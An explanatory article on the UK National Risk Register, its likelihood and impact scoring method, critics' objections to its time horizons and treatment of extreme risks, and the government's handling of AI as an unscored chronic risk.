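# The UK National Risk Register and criticism of how it handles AI risk

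## What the register is and how it scores a risk

The National Risk Register is the British government's public list of emergencies that could seriously harm the United Kingdom, such as pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks, power failures and cyber attacks. It is published by the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, and the latest edition dates from 14 July 2026. A typical entry describes a bad but plausible version of an event and gives it one score for likelihood and another for impact. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no scored entry because the government classes it as a long-term pressure rather than an emergency. That choice has drawn criticism, mainly from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, and much of the argument depends on how the scoring works.

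### Editions, sources and users

The first register came out in 2008, and new editions followed in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The list grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023 and 95 in 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) divides the 95 into 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The register has grown from 52 pages in 2008 to 223, according to *UK National Risk Register 2026* (2026), a post on the infectious disease blog Avian Flu Diary.

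The register is based on a secret document, the National Security Risk Assessment, which the UK government (2025) describes as its single authoritative statement of the most serious acute risks to the country. Each risk belongs to a department or other public body, which assesses it with help from government scientists, the intelligence agencies, the devolved governments and outside experts. The assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022 used some 25,000 pieces of data, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, which describes the 2023 edition of the register. That edition was the first to match the classified assessment in structure, content and method. Since the 2025 edition the process has been "dynamic", so departments can reassess a single risk whenever the evidence changes.

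The Cabinet Office groups especially sensitive risks with similar ones and publishes only the average of their scores. For example, attacks with conventional weapons on gas, electricity, fuel and nuclear sites share one dot on the chart, so readers cannot work out the score for any one of them.

The government writes the register for people who plan for emergencies: businesses, charities, operators of power and water networks, and academics who might challenge the assessments. It runs a separate website, Prepare, for the general public. Much of the register's practical use is local. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main emergency responders to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time, and the London Borough of Hillingdon's *multi agency community risk register*, for example, uses the national register as a reference point. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships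 of emergency services, councils and health bodies that draw up such registers for their areas. Use among businesses is less consistent. Just over 40% of organisations consult national or industry registers when they scan for coming threats, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the Business Continuity Institute (BCI), a professional body.

### From scenario to matrix

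A risk has to meet a threshold before it enters the classified assessment. According to an older internal description of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, officials generally wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For attacks, they could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable. An event that scored zero on several kinds of impact was unlikely to qualify.

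The responsible department then chooses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after planners have set aside highly unlikely extremes. This lets them prepare for something worse than the most likely outcome without trying to prepare for everything imaginable. The definition sets no numerical threshold for plausibility, so the cut-off is a matter of judgement and can vary widely between risks, as two entries in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) show. The scenario for foot and mouth disease, a livestock infection, involves the culling of about 1.9 million animals. The 2001 outbreak led to the culling of more than 6 million, but officials judge that better controls on moving livestock have since made a repeat on that scale too unlikely to plan for. The scored scenario for an accident at a British nuclear power station is one that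 the government itself calls extremely unlikely, because the law requires planning for events far beyond a reasonable worst case.

Experts from government, industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the department's work. They correct or refine the evidence, point out uncertainties, help resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores and add long-term trends that the department may have missed. The government says this guards against groupthink.

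Likelihood is the percentage chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards (non-malicious risks) the period is five years, a span that the government lengthened in 2023. For deliberate threats such as terrorism and cyber attacks (malicious risks) it is two years, on the ground that such threats change faster. Departments estimate non-malicious risks from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious ones, analysts weigh the intent of possible attackers against their capability and the vulnerability of the target, and turn the result into a percentage too. The percentage then gives a score from 1 to 5:

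- 1: under 0.2%
- 2: 0.2–1%
- 3: 1–5%
- 4: 5–25%
- 5: over 25%

Each boundary is five times the one below it. The government says the top band starts as low as 25% because every event in the assessment is relatively unlikely. Its 2026 guide calls a score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance, "high", while the standard scale of probability words used by British intelligence analysts calls the same range "highly unlikely". Both are correct, because "high" is relative to the other risks on the list, while "highly unlikely" describes the probability itself.

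The two periods also make it harder to compare risks directly, which the common scale is meant to allow. If the chance *P* over *n* years is spread evenly and each year is independent of the last, the chance in any one year is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). A score of 4 then means roughly 1% to 5.6% a year for a natural hazard, where *n* = 5, and roughly 2.5% to 13.4% a year for an attack, where *n* = 2. An attack can therefore be more than twice as likely in any one year as a natural hazard assigned the same percentage.

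The lowest likelihood band tops out at 0.2% over five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. If the old entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 still applies, two risks in this band can differ forty-fold in annual likelihood and get the same score.

Impact has seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which takes in deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services, from transport and schools to food, water and energy
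- the economy
- the environment
- security, meaning the police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice
- international relations and order

The department scores each dimension from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and then combines the seven into one overall score. The published method contains no formula for this step, though the 2026 guide indicates that the most severe consequences drive the result. The scoring concentrates on harm inside the UK, even for events that begin abroad. For deaths and economic cost the 2025 edition gives these thresholds:

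| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

They appear to hold for 2026 as well. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on the new edition, states that a "moderate" cyber attack on data centres corresponds to up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

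The scale for deaths, like the one for likelihood, rises about fivefold at each step, but it stops at 1,000. An event that killed 1,500 people and one that killed a million would both score 5 on this measure. If the scale continued at the same rate, the pandemic scenario, with 840,000 deaths, would score 9.

The overall likelihood and impact scores place the risk on a five-by-five matrix. Assessors also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the assessment. On each risk's own page, lines extending from its dot on the matrix show the uncertainty. Where a risk could take substantially different forms, the Cabinet Office plots each form separately and labels it with a letter, as it does for coastal, river and surface water flooding.

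### A pandemic and a power cut

The pandemic entry illustrates the method. Before 2023, officials based the scenario on an influenza-like illness, but after COVID-19 they broadened it to a more generic respiratory pandemic. In the current version, up to half the population falls ill. The 2025 edition adds that 4% of those with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, that means up to 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and about 840,000 dead. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months, in one or more waves.

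These figures describe an unmitigated pandemic. The planners do not factor in changes in people's behaviour or government measures that slow transmission, so 840,000 is the toll without a response, not an estimate of the final toll. The entry lists what a response would need, such as disease surveillance, mass testing, contact tracing, stocks of protective equipment and plans for managing excess deaths. It also covers variations, including a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection.

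The pandemic scenario's deaths alone are more than 800 times the threshold for a catastrophic impact, so it scores 5 for impact. The government puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years, which scores 4. In 2026 only one other risk, the failure of water infrastructure and loss of drinking water, has both a catastrophic impact and a likelihood that high, so the BCI names these two as the most severe on the list. But when the BCI surveyed practitioners among its members, only 3.4% named a pandemic or other non-occupational disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years.

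A national power outage also has a catastrophic impact score in 2026, but the government considers it less likely than a pandemic. The scenario in the 2025 edition is a total failure of Great Britain's electricity transmission system in winter, when demand is high. Everyone without a backup generator loses power at once and without warning. Phones, internet, water, sewage, fuel and gas then begin to fail. Engineers reconnect small pockets of customers within hours and build a stable "skeletal network" within days. Fully restoring power could take up to seven days, although some critical services might take months to recover.

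Great Britain has never had a nationwide blackout, so officials can't calculate how often one happens from the country's own history. They look at cases abroad, including a failure in South America in 2019 and, for the 2026 edition, the voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025. A week without electricity and nine months or more of disease are very different emergencies, but both score 5, so the score doesn't show which is worse. That information is in the written entries, and planners who rely on the matrix alone will miss it.

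### Acute and chronic risks

Every risk on the matrix is acute, meaning it is a distinct, time-bound event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire, flood or terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear down security, the economy or ways of life over many years. The government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance (the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure) and AI.

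The register does not score chronic risks, which officials assess separately. The government's reasons are that the emergency planners who use the register need discrete events to plan for, and that estimates of probability and impact work less well for a problem that is already under way and spreads through many systems at once. Climate change, for example, has no obvious moment at which it "occurs", so there is no natural way to state the chance that it will occur within five years. Governments also deal with chronic risks mostly through long-term policy rather than emergency services.

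Acute and chronic risks overlap. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections. The government acknowledges these links, and whenever it updates the assessment, the departments responsible for acute risks must provide evidence of how chronic risks show up in them and make them worse. A chronic risk can therefore raise the score of a flood or a cyber attack, even though it has no score of its own.

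### A planning tool

In its press release for the latest edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool for professionals and says it is not meant to predict events. Officials deliberately make the scenarios worse than what they expect, and they do not list every risk. They choose risks that together represent the kinds of harm the country might face, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services. They then build general capabilities, including stockpiles and expert response teams, that would help whatever the cause.

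Under this approach, a danger can be missing from the register even if the government has not judged it impossible or unimportant, and preparations for listed emergencies may still help against it. They help more when its consequences closely resemble those of a listed risk. A fuel reserve for hospital generators, for example, helps in any blackout, whether a storm or a cyber attack caused it. Existing preparations would help much less in an emergency that required specialist skills or legal powers unlike those for any listed risk. A risk with its own entry has a department responsible for assessing it, a written scenario and a published list of the capabilities that a response would require.

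## Criticism of the short horizon and the neglect of extreme risks, 2020 to 2023

### What COVID-19 exposed

The 2017 edition of the register had two entries for serious outbreaks of human disease. The entry for pandemic influenza described a scenario in which up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. The entry for emerging infectious diseases, which included new coronaviruses, allowed for several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on how the country assesses and plans for risk.

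Officials gave both the new disease and influenza entries a likelihood score of 4 out of 5 over five years. The death toll from COVID-19 fell well inside their range for influenza, but they had wrongly assumed that only influenza could kill on that scale. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge of the assessment, told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" on influenza as the form a pandemic would take.

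Officials had some warning that their planning was too narrow. In 2016 health officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak in Britain of MERS, another coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that arose again in 2020. A larger exercise that year, Cygnus, showed that the influenza plans were insufficient for a severe pandemic, so a better entry for coronaviruses would not have been enough without better plans.

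In the 2023 edition, the UK government explained that it had previously assumed a plan for pandemic influenza would largely serve for other diseases that spread easily by the respiratory route. In July 2024, the first report of Baroness Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry found "fatal strategic flaws" in the assessment of risk. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the Inquiry's finding that SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale foreseeable, and that leaving such a scenario out was "a fundamental error" by the health department and the Secretariat. The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk.

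This is strong evidence against planning around one version of a danger, but much weaker evidence that the register's time horizon was too short, because the entry that failed already covered five years and had a high likelihood score.

### The case the critics made in 2021

Criticism of the short horizon came from a broader argument. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof*, whose lead authors were the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the Centre's two heads, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. In September researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent evidence to the Cabinet Office, which was drafting a national resilience strategy. The Lords committee reported in December, after hearing 85 witnesses and reading the less highly classified of the two versions of the National Security Risk Assessment.

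The critics defined "extreme risk" differently. Ord and colleagues meant threats with global reach, including existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The Lords committee's definition also covered national and regional disasters, so a long blackout confined to Britain could count. Both groups found that the assessment handled such risks badly. *Future Proof* said that it tended to exclude future and low-probability risks and did not clearly define a reasonable worst case. The committee found a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks.

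The House of Lords committee looked most closely at the time horizon. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks and scored each on its chance of happening in the next two years. Hargreaves defended the short period, saying that officials can describe the near future in more detail and become less certain about a risk's direction as they look further ahead. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed, saying, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee sided with Vallance. It concluded that the two-year period led officials to underrate unlikely and chronic risks, and that assessments of fast-changing risks would go out of date. It proposed a five-year period with annual reassessment, plus a separate 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks. *Extreme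 Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a later Centre for the Study of Existential Risk paper by Ord, Mercer and the centre's head, asked for a period "well beyond two years" without choosing a number.

In the Cambridge evidence, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) disputed the suggestion in the government's consultation paper that it might not be practicable to plan for "statistically unlikely" existential risks. They argued that governments already prepare for some very unlikely disasters. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next century may be one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies run planetary defence programmes. They added that small yearly chances build up. Some models put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year, which comes to nearly 60% over a lifetime of about 77 years. The 1.17%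 is an upper figure from models of something that has happened too rarely to measure, so the 60% is no more reliable, but the risk still accumulates at lower yearly rates. The researchers conceded that a few dangers, such as supernovae, may be too rare to plan for.

All three groups wanted the government to examine vulnerability, meaning how badly a given shock would hurt the country and how well existing defences would hold. *Future Proof* called for a check on how effective and well documented those defences were. Maas and colleagues wanted officials to identify weak points in infrastructure and existing conditions that would make a disaster worse. The Lords committee proposed a second matrix plotting impact against vulnerability. This approach appeals partly because officials can inspect a weak power grid even when they have little idea how likely an attack on it is. The committee noted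 that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

On AI, *Future Proof* distinguished deliberate misuse, accidents and slower damage to political and economic structures, and warned that a human-level system whose goals did not match human ones would be an extreme risk. It called for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, £200,000 a year to stress-test computer and AI systems, and a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Cambridge researchers also wanted the state to monitor AI systematically, because they thought convening experts now and then was too slow and informal. They proposed outside audits and shared records of incidents, especially for AI in critical infrastructure. The Lords committee took evidence on AI as one of several case studies, but its most relevant finding was about technology in general. A group at the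 Alan Turing Institute had told it that officials should assess a risk's "velocity", the speed at which it can go from unlikely to likely. These proposals were mostly about research, monitoring and safeguards, and the demand for a scored AI emergency came later.

### The government's reply

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) accepted much of the committee's advice on the assessment. Officials would look up to five years ahead "where appropriate", use several scenarios for risks that could take substantially different forms, and update entries continuously. They would assess chronic risks separately, by a different method. They refused to extend the period for malicious risks because they judged the uncertainty "unacceptably high beyond 2 years".

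Other answers were less definite. The Cabinet Office promised to show more clearly how existing assessments took account of vulnerability, and to consider a more focused approach, but did not commit to the second matrix or to a 15-year assessment. It deferred a decision on a Government Chief Risk Officer, a single official accountable for risk management across government, which both the committee and *Future Proof* had called for. The government had already said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk from non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. The Cambridge researchers welcomed that statement and asked for the resilience strategy to build on it.

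### How much difference the horizon makes

Some arithmetic shows what the argument over two, five or more years is worth. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real risk. Suppose an event has a constant 0.4% chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. Its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.996^*n*. On the likelihood scale in the 2023 register, that gives:

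| Horizon | Chance of at least one event | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.8% | 2 |
| 5 years | 2.0% | 3 |
| 15 years | 5.8% | 4 |
| 25 years | 9.5% | 4 |

The event is the same in every row, but its score rises from 2 to 4. If ministers give less attention to low scores, a short horizon will reduce the attention they give to rare events.

However, a longer horizon would not move rare risks above common ones, because it raises the probability of every risk with a constant yearly chance. It would also put more risks in the top band, which starts at 25%. An event with a 5% yearly chance has a 23% chance of happening within five years and a 72% chance within 25. Officials would need new bands if they extended the current matrix to 25 years, because planners would otherwise learn less from it about the more common emergencies.

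The horizon matters more when a risk is growing, because it can then change how risks rank. For example, a risk that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in the first year and doubles each year would have a total chance of 0.3% over two years, the same as a steady risk of 0.15% a year. Over five years, the growing risk would reach 3.1% and the steady one 0.75%. Over eight years, the figures would be 23% and 1.2%. A two-year assessment would leave out nearly all of the growing risk's eight-year total, and a five-year assessment would still leave out most of it.

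Continuous updating lets officials raise the score as the danger grows, but the higher score may come too late for preparations that take many years, such as building infrastructure or training a specialist workforce. However, the same example also supports Hargreaves's worry about long forecasts. If the yearly chance grew by half each year instead of doubling, the eight-year figure would be about 5% instead of 23%, and officials would rarely know the growth rate well enough to choose between the two. A long-range assessment of a growing risk would therefore have to show a wide range, which is hard to do with a single dot on a matrix.

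### Where the extremes go

Very severe events can be left off the matrix even if the horizon is long enough. One reason is that officials deliberately discard highly unlikely variations when they write a scenario. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that the gap between the very worst case, the reasonable worst case and the most probable case could be enormous. The register publishes a score for only one point in that range, unless officials decide that another form of the risk needs its own scenario.

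The second reason is that the top impact band has no upper limit, so the matrix can rank the smaller of two disasters as the more serious risk. In another invented example, one event would kill 2 million people and has a 0.5% chance of happening over five years, while another would kill 2,000 and has a 20% chance. They score 2 and 4 for likelihood, and both score 5 for deaths. If their overall impact scores are also equal, the smaller event ranks higher. But the expected number of deaths (deaths multiplied by probability) is 10,000 for the larger event and 400 for the smaller one.

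Expected deaths are not the only sensible basis for priorities. The government does not claim that the matrix ranks risks for spending, and Vallance warned the committee against using it that way. But another witness, the biosecurity researcher Piers Millett, said that people easily focus too much on likelihood and forget that some rare events are too large to set aside. Capping the matrix's impact scale encourages people to overlook such events.

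In his book *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. This is one philosopher's judgement and covers all causes together. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.9% in five years, which would score 2 for likelihood. Even with his estimate, the matrix would not distinguish the end of humanity from a much smaller catastrophe with the same odds.

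Officials answer that the people who use the register have to decide how many beds, generators or protective suits to buy, and that a scenario in which a tenth of humanity dies is of little use to a local council making those decisions. They also argue that a credible scenario is easier to defend when money is short. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords committee that trying to cover everything was unlikely to be productive, because many dangers are impossible to anticipate.

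The government also relies on its general capabilities, which the Cabinet Office says provide some protection against unforeseen risks too. The benchmark for these capabilities is the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which set out the greatest plausible scale and duration of common problems. Officials base the assumptions on the impacts of all the risks in the classified assessment. The critics did not reject this approach, and the Lords committee wanted officials to organise the whole assessment around common consequences, with a shorter list of very high-consequence risks and others that need specialised plans.

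The disagreement is therefore about how much general preparation can cover. The planning assumptions are scaled to the listed scenarios, so they leave out any extremes that the scenarios leave out. COVID-19 revealed a different weakness, which was that planning for a high death toll had not given the country the right tools. The influenza scenario had allowed for more deaths than the pandemic caused, but Ord and colleagues pointed out that the influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Witnesses told the Lords committee that the country also lacked the capacity to continue community testing, which stopped in March 2020.

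### Five years for some risks

The new method came into use in the autumn 2022 assessment and became public in the 2023 register. The UK government lengthened the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five, because it believed it could assess them with confidence over five years, but kept the period for malicious risks at two. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the increase but argued that it was too small. In December 2022, when the government announced the change in its Resilience Framework, the Centre's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* called for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, possibly in a separate register. It also repeated the request for a vulnerability assessment.

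An accident with a constant yearly chance of 0.4% now scores 3 for likelihood, while an attack with the same chance still scores 2. The split also means that officials assess similar disasters over different periods depending on their cause. They look five years ahead for a natural pandemic but two for the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen, although *Future Proof* considered human-caused pandemics the greater concern for this century. Under the same rule, they would assess the risk of an accident involving an AI system over five years and the risk of a criminal using the same system over two.

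In the 2023 reform, the government kept the two-year period for malicious risks because it judged longer forecasts of them too uncertain. But if such a threat is growing, a two-year assessment understates it. The reform did not add a longer-range assessment of malicious risks.

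## AI enters the register as a chronic risk, 2023 to 2025

### From a trend to a risk

The 2023 edition was the first to treat AI as a risk in its own right. The 2020 edition had mentioned AI in one sentence of a section on long-term trends. The UK government wrote there that AI and quantum technologies would change how the economy functions and how people work, and that much of this change might be beneficial. It did not assess the likelihood or impact of any long-term trend. The 2020 entries on cyber attacks and disinformation, which officials and critics would later link to AI, do not mention it.

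The new edition came out on 3 August 2023. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, said AI was transforming the world and bringing both opportunities and risks. The main passage on AI is in the method chapter, in three pages on chronic risks that follow the matrix. After discussing climate change and antimicrobial resistance, the government wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples were an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly.

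Neither example is clearly an acute risk. A country loses competitiveness over years, and emergency services can do nothing about it. Disinformation can cause sudden trouble, as when people burned mobile phone masts in 2020 after false claims that 5G was linked to COVID-19, but the 2023 edition dropped the separate entry for disinformation that the 2020 edition had. The government acknowledged that AI could contribute to emergencies but did not identify a specific one.

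A separate box on AI added little about the dangers beyond mentioning "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about how far AI would transform society. It then said that ministers had set up a Foundation Models Taskforce, were about to host the first global summit on AI safety, and planned a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. The boxes on other chronic risks contained figures, such as 7,600 deaths a year in the UK from antimicrobial resistance and a cost of at least £37 billion a year from serious and organised crime, but the AI box had no figures for harm. None of the register's 89 entries was about AI either, so the register had no reasonable worst-case scenario, scores or list of required response capabilities for AI.

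News reports disagreed about what had changed. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* listed AI among the risks in the register. Tech Monitor (2023), a technology news site, reported that AI appeared for the first time, although a sentence in the 2020 register had already mentioned it. Owen (2023) wrote in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* that the government had dropped AI, along with climate change and other chronic risks. AI had never had a scored entry, though antimicrobial resistance and organised crime lost theirs in 2023.

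Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, complained on the day of publication that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. Tech Monitor reported that he wanted the Prime Minister to create a National Security Council sub-committee to monitor the dangers of AI. He also called for the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of international talks on AI, to work with technology companies to speed up investment in AI safety. The complaint about length was fair, since the register had 89 full entries and gave AI a few paragraphs. But a longer passage among the chronic risks would not have given emergency planners a scenario to prepare for.

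### What the Centre asked for

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was more positive about the edition as a whole. Its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) praised the government for publishing many risks that had previously appeared only in the classified assessment, for looking five years ahead at non-malicious risks, and for recognising that pandemics usually come from new pathogens. It also welcomed the planned central risk function for AI. It called the edition a step in the right direction and listed ten areas for further work, including the pandemic figures, which it thought too low, and the small number of scenarios for war between major powers.

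AI came first on the list. The Centre objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the government had acknowledged that its effects were both chronic and acute. For example, the Centre said AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks, and misinformation and disinformation. The response did not mention loss of control or propose a scenario in which an AI system itself causes the emergency. The government could have met much of the objection without adding a new entry, by revising the scenarios and scores for cyber attacks and accidents where AI made them worse. This would not have worked for disinformation, which no longer had an entry.

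Several of the Centre's more general requests also matter for AI. It again asked officials to assess vulnerability for acute risks, as the government was already planning to do for chronic ones. The assessment would cover existing defences, crisis response plans, and the source and speed of the risk. For AI, officials could check whether a hospital could keep treating patients after malicious code disabled its computers, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

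The Centre also asked the government to explore how risks interact. Its example was a simultaneous attack on a NATO member, crippling cyber attacks on Britain's electricity and telecommunications networks, and release of a biological agent in London. AI is another reason to study such combinations, because a single advance could make several kinds of attack easier.

As an invented example, suppose two kinds of attack each have a 1% chance of happening within two years, but a new AI tool has a 10% chance of spreading and raising both figures to 11%. The attacks are otherwise unconnected. Each attack then has an overall chance of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Two unrelated attacks with a 2% chance each would both happen in 0.04% of cases. With the shared cause, both happen in 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (11%)² = 0.13% of cases, more than three times as often. Each attack's likelihood score on the matrix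 would be the same with or without the shared cause.

The Centre also wanted the register to name the department or team responsible for each risk, especially for risks that cut across departments, and to list actions to reduce each risk, with deadlines. The 2020 edition included short sections on what the government was doing about each risk, but the 2023 edition left out most of this and concentrated on response and recovery. Clear responsibility is particularly important for AI because its effects fall across many departments. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals, for example, could involve the health department, the science department, the police and the national cyber security agency.

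The last of the ten points was that the government, having removed chronic risks from the register, should assess them promptly. The Centre also repeated its call for the assessment to look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks. For AI, this was a more ambitious request than adding it to the existing entries on cyber attacks. Those additions would mostly have described current technology, whereas a 25-year assessment that included extreme risks would have had to consider whether far more capable systems could cause a catastrophe.

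### The unpublished AI Risk Register

The central risk function started work in autumn 2023 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It brings together policymakers and AI experts, and one of its main jobs is to maintain the AI Risk Register, an internal list of individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society.

Ministers at first promised to consult outsiders on the register. In February 2024 the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation on AI policy, announced targeted consultations with regulators, academics, civil society and industry. A ministerial statement of 6 February said these would begin in spring (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Soon afterwards, an MP asked how many risks were on the list. The department's written answer gave no number but went further than the statement, saying that the government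 had committed to publishing the register and that publication would "commence from Spring 2024" (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

The government did not publish it that spring, and Labour won the general election in July. In September an MP asked whether the new government planned to introduce an AI risk register, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that one had existed since 2023. In December a member of the House of Lords asked about the register that the previous government had announced in February. Lord Vallance, now a minister, answered (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He was the former chief scientific adviser who had criticised the two-year outlook in 2021. He described the register much as Clark had and added that the government was considering how best to engage the wider public on AI risks. He did not commit to publishing the register or give a date.

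Officials may have good reasons to keep parts of the AI Risk Register secret, since a detailed entry on how AI could help someone make a biological weapon might be useful to that person. But the Cabinet Office already publishes averaged scores for attacks on nuclear sites and other sensitive risks, and it could have treated AI in a similar way. Without a public version, people outside government cannot tell whether the AI Risk Register contains emergency scenarios, estimates of likelihood or anything about loss of control. The list shows that officials are tracking AI risks, but it does not resolve the Centre's objection, because local planners and businesses have no access to it.

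### The 2025 edition

The next edition of the National Risk Register, published on 16 January 2025, contained even less about AI than the last. The UK government repeated the 2023 sentence on misinformation and competitiveness word for word, including the remark about chronic and acute risks. It removed the separate box on AI, and the new foreword did not mention AI. AI did appear in a table of 26 chronic risks, as "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)".

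The table came from the new process for assessing chronic risks that the government had promised in 2023. Work was still under way in February 2024, according to an update to the UK Government's *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022). By January 2025 officials had identified the 26 risks, but their analysis remained classified. Readers knew that the government had assessed AI as a chronic risk but could not see its conclusions. A public version did not appear until 8 July 2025, almost two years after chronic risks left the register.

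### AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It contains 25 of the 26 risk assessments; the government held back the one on end-to-end encryption for further review. Officials first gathered published evidence and asked experts inside and outside government to challenge it. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to imagine how each risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They did not score the risks for likelihood or impact.

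The method also has no fixed time frame. The AI entry has a short-term part and a longer-term part, neither with dates. The clearest time frame comes in an exercise for businesses and other organisations, in which they choose a scenario and imagine its consequences after two to three, three to five, and five to 20 years. In the sample scenario, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and firms cannot hire enough skilled staff to defend themselves.

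The AI entry runs to four pages and concentrates on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It names far more harms than the register had:

- biased decisions, especially affecting vulnerable groups
- "data poisoning", in which attackers corrupt the data used to train a system
- breaches of privacy and copyright
- fraud, convincing disinformation and child sexual abuse material
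- cyber attacks by people who previously lacked the skill
- job losses, which could also reduce tax revenue
- greater inequality and energy use

For the longer term, the entry discusses uncertainty about employment and a possible AI arms race between countries, which would make it harder to agree on how to control misuse.

The entry does not mention loss of control. Its closest remark is that rapid advances may outpace safety measures. Catastrophe appears only indirectly, in a diagram that links AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". The register gives the largest attacks of this kind its highest impact score, so the diagram identifies a route from AI to a catastrophic emergency. But the entry does not estimate how much AI increases the danger or describe how such an attack might unfold.

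The guidance for organisations also discourages dwelling on extremes. It tells participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely, but warns that workshops often become "overly utopian or dystopian" and suggests asking about the upside or downside to bring the discussion back. Avoiding extremes is reasonable advice for a company thinking about its future workforce, but a weak basis for studying extreme risks.

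### How far the government met the requests

The government came closest on interacting risks. The AI entry connects AI to seven other risks, including fraud, organised crime and cyber attacks, and gives a reason for each connection. However, officials ranked the most connected risks by counting their links, which does not show how strong or harmful each link is. AI's possible role in designing bioweapons therefore counts the same as its effect on the market power of technology companies. The entry also has no worked example of several emergencies happening at once, the situation the Centre had described.

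The government only partly addressed AI as an acute risk. The entry covers two of the Centre's three examples, cyber attacks and disinformation, but does not connect AI to accidents. More importantly, officials still had not written an AI scenario with a likelihood, an impact and a list of response capabilities. A hospital manager or local council could learn from the analysis that AI might make cyber attacks worse, but not how much worse an attack they should prepare for.

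The response on vulnerability was also partial. The AI entry briefly lists vulnerabilities, such as jobs made up of repetitive tasks, but does not examine how well existing defences would hold. In its Resilience Action Plan, published on the same day, the UK government promised to review how the classified assessment treats vulnerability, but that review is mainly about people who might suffer more than others in an emergency, such as those without a car in a flood-risk area. The government also promised to have specialists challenge the next review of national response capabilities, which is closer to what the Centre wanted but is not specific to AI.

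Acute risks already had lead departments, but AI is a chronic risk and so falls outside the National Security Risk Assessment. The AI entry describes the work of bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems, but it does not name a department responsible for the risk as a whole or set deadlines for reducing it. The government also cautions that the measures listed in the analysis may not represent current policy.

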